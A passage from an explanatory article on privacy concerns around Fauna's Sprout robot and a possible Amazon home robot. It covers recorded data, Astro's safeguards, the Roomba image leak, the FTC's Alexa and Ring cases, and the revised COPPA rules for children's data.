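It is also unclear whether the robot will be based on Sprout. Newsroom America wrote in its headline that Amazon is rebuilding its home robot effort around "Fauna's Humanoid Sprout". That is a reasonable guess, because Fauna's engineers are in the group and their robot already works. However, Astro's engineers have more experience with wheels, which are cheaper than legs and stay upright when the power fails. Amazon could put Sprout's soft covers, expressive face and yielding arms on a wheeled base.

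The first firm evidence may come from the FCC, which publishes some details of the devices it authorises for sale, though companies can keep photographs and manuals confidential for a time.

Amazon has not confirmed a connection with its voice assistant, Alexa, either. Alexa would be an obvious choice, since Astro uses it and Lab126 developed the Echo. Amazon does not appear to have announced any of these details by early December.

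### What Sprout records

Sprout needs cameras and microphones to do its job. Because it walks, it can film every room it can enter, while a doorbell camera films only one doorway. The table shows the main kinds of data Sprout handles, based on the description in *Fauna Sprout*.

| Data | What Sprout's software does with it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth images | Uses them to navigate, and streams live video to an operator's headset | Faces, possessions and what people are doing |
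| Room maps | Builds them on the robot and uses them to plan routes | The size and layout of rooms, and large furniture |
| Speech | Listens for "hey robot", then turns the request into text | Voices, names and private conversations |
| Operator sessions | Saves images and movements when the operator chooses to record | Everyone and everything in view |
| Diagnostic logs | Saves sensor data and events so that developers can replay a fault | Where and when the robot moved, and sometimes what it saw |

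A robot's map of a home can reveal details about the household even without pictures. With cells 5 cm wide, a map of an 80-square-metre flat with 2.5-metre ceilings would have 1.6 million cells, and a baby's cot measuring 120 by 60 cm would cover an area of 24 by 12 cells. Somebody looking at the map could probably tell that the household had a baby. A map of the kind Carlone studies might also label the cot.

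Speech is the data most likely to leave the building, because the speech services that Sprout supports best, from Deepgram and ElevenLabs, run outside the robot. Customers can process speech locally instead, but an outside company still receives the words if it hosts the language model that interprets the request. A school that wanted to keep everything in the building would also need a local language model.

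The program that listens for "hey robot" can also mistake other speech for the phrase and start an unwanted recording. Fauna's paper doesn't report how often this happens, but at a hypothetical rate of once every ten hours, a robot that spent 30 hours a week in a classroom would start three unwanted recordings a week.

During teleoperation, the person wearing the headset can see and hear the room even if nobody is recording. This raises few new concerns when the operator is in the same laboratory, but a family might be less comfortable with a stranger in another city seeing and hearing their home.

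### What Fauna may do with the data

Fauna Robotics' *Privacy Policy* (2025), which predates both Sprout's launch and the sale to Amazon, allows the company to collect sensor data and activity logs from people's use of its products, and to use personal data for research and product development. These permissions are broad, but they don't show that Fauna routinely receives camera images from customers' robots.

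The policy does not cover the practices of Fauna's business customers. A hotel that recorded its guests with Sprout would therefore have to set its own rules and explain them. Universities usually need approval from an ethics committee before they study people, and a parent's permission before they study children.

Fauna also says it does not knowingly collect personal data from anyone under 18 and will delete any it discovers. But Sprout is meant for schools, and a child's face could appear in a log that a customer sends to Fauna to get a fault fixed, even though children don't create accounts to play with the robot.

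If another company takes over Fauna, the policy allows Fauna to transfer all the personal data it holds to the new owner. Amazon could therefore have received some of this data in March 2026, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### What Astro suggests about an Amazon robot

Astro is a better guide than Sprout to how Amazon might handle data from a household product. Sprout's buyers choose their own speech services and write their own applications, but Amazon made those choices for Astro's owners. Amazon lists these safeguards for Astro, in addition to the off button and the off-limits areas:

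- Astro processes the sensor data it uses for navigation on the robot. It sends video to Amazon's servers only for features such as video calls, remote viewing and security recordings.
- A light on its mast turns green when it is streaming video.
- It stores no audio and sends none to the servers until it detects a wake word.
- Face recognition is optional. The pictures stay on the robot, and Amazon deletes a person's face data if Astro has not recognised that person for 18 months.
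- A parent has to give permission before a child can use the children's service or enrol in face recognition.

These protections are useful, especially the off button, which cuts power to the cameras and microphones instead of relying on software to ignore them. A walking robot could probably stay upright with its cameras off, since Sprout balances without its camera, but it could not move around safely. Fauna's specifications for Sprout list no switch for the camera or microphones.

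Astro's protections also have exceptions. It sends map data to Amazon's servers, and Amazon may use the data to improve its services. People near the robot can normally cancel a remote viewing session before it starts, but not when Astro is in "Away" mode or investigating something it has detected. An owner who left Astro in "Away" mode could therefore start watching a babysitter before the babysitter could refuse, although a button on the robot's screen ends the session.

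An Amazon robot that used Alexa would probably send more speech to outside computers than a carefully configured Sprout. Under its *Alexa Terms of Use*, Amazon records, processes and retains what people say to the assistant. In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let owners of some Echo models keep their voice recordings on the device.

### Private pictures from test Roombas

The maker of a home robot can lose control of private images before the robot goes on sale. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that workers in Venezuela had shared pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet.

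iRobot had given the test robots to employees and paid testers in 2020. It sent their recordings to Scale AI, an American company whose contractors label images so that software can learn to recognise objects. iRobot said that the testers had agreed in writing to share the data, and that the robots carried stickers warning of video recording. It also said that ordinary Roombas did not have the test versions' modifications. Some testers later told the magazine that they had not understood that strangers would look at the pictures.

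The people who shared the Roomba pictures had access to them for their jobs, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented the leak. iRobot could have blurred faces or labelled the most private scenes itself. Amazon was not responsible for the leak, because it never completed its purchase of iRobot, but its home robot team will probably need recordings from real homes, and people may have to label them.

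The security flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in early 2026 was a different problem because it affected robots people had already bought.

### Children's recordings on Alexa

In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking children's privacy law with Alexa. They alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. They also alleged that it kept some users' location data for years after promising that they could delete it.

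Amazon disputed the allegations and denied breaking the law but agreed to settle, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. A federal court entered the order on 19 July, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children’s Data*.

The penalty was $25 million, about 22 minutes of sales for a company that sells $600 billion a year. The other terms probably matter more. Amazon has to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. It also has to delete children's personal information when a parent asks, and it may not mislead users about what it keeps. According to the FTC, Amazon also may not use voice and location data to create or improve products after a user has asked it to delete that data.

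The FTC alleged that Amazon had a commercial reason to keep the recordings. Children's speech differs from adults', so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. A company that wanted to teach a robot to play with children would have the same reason to keep recordings of their voices and movements.

### Ring's videos and the order to delete models

The same day it announced the Alexa case, the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of failing to protect customers' videos. According to the complaint, Ring let any employee or contractor watch private recordings. One employee spent several months viewing thousands of videos of women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring also allegedly used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, relying on a general right, buried in its terms, to use recordings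 for "product improvement and development."

Hackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 American Ring customers. Some used passwords stolen from other services, and others guessed passwords by trying huge numbers of them. They watched live video and used the cameras' speakers to threaten people and shout racist abuse at children. Ring had suffered such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but did not introduce multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, until 2019.

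Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, after the earliest of these events but before some of the later attacks. Amazon denied breaking the law in this case too, and said Ring had fixed the problems before the investigation began.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, though *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), from the American privacy group EPIC, calls the payment a fine. In April 2024 the FTC announced 117,044 payments totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

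Ring also had to introduce a security programme, limit staff access to videos, and delete customer videos and face data from before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had derived from those videos. A similar order could be expensive for a robot company, because training blends many recordings into a single policy and engineers usually can't remove one family's contribution cleanly. If a company had trained a policy on 50,000 hours of recordings and had no right to use 500 of them, it might have to retrain the policy without those 500 hours.

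The Ring case also points to a risk with home robots. A hacker who took over a Ring camera could frighten a child through its speaker, and one who took over a mobile robot could also follow the child into another room.

### Children's privacy rules in 2026

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It protects children under 13 and applies to online services aimed at them or whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. Operators must normally tell parents what they collect, get parents' consent and let them delete the data. Internet-connected toys can count as online services, so a home robot could too.

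The FTC finished a major revision of its COPPA rule in January 2025, and several of the changes matter for robots. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the revised rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026).

Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, which software can use to recognise a person. The rule's examples, quoted in InfoLawGroup's *Little Data, Big Requirements*, include voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. A robot that learned to recognise children by their faces or gait would therefore collect protected data. Photographs, videos and voice recordings of children already counted as personal information before the revision.

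Companies also need a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they cannot keep it indefinitely, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children’s Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection* (2025). In the Alexa case, the government had accused Amazon of keeping such data indefinitely. The limit conflicts with how robot developers like to work, because an old recording may become useful again whenever they train a better control policy.

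Parents now get a separate choice about sharing a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service (Nordqvist, 2026, *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use*). If a classroom application for Sprout sent a child's question to a speech company just for transcription, the maker would probably not need the extra permission, but it probably would if the speech company kept the recording to train its own models.

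This protection would limit Amazon much less, since Amazon could make the robot, run the speech service and train the models itself. Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) says the company uses children's information to provide and improve its products and services. A parent who permits Amazon to collect a child's data therefore also agrees to its use in some product development. Without that permission, Amazon may still process a child's voice to answer a request, but it says it does not store the recording.

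The FTC considered letting school districts authorise companies to collect pupils' data, as some education companies wanted, but left that exemption out of the final rule. Andrew Liddell, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing education companies, told K-12 Dive that the exemption would have taken away parents' ability to object. Under older FTC guidance, schools can still consent on parents' behalf in some cases, if the company uses the data only for education. COPPA generally doesn't apply to non-profit universities, so research ethics rules would cover much of the research with Sprout instead.

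A robot for the whole family would be harder to fit into children's privacy law than a toy or a classroom application. The Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) adds a definition for "mixed audience" services, which are aimed partly at children. Such a service can ask users their age before it collects their data. A website can do this with a form, but a robot may film a child before it can ask.

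Amazon warns that Alexa does not always recognise a child's voice on Astro, and that parental controls may not apply when it fails to. A robot that recognised every child in its household would still have no profile for a visiting friend, whose parents might not know that the house had a robot.
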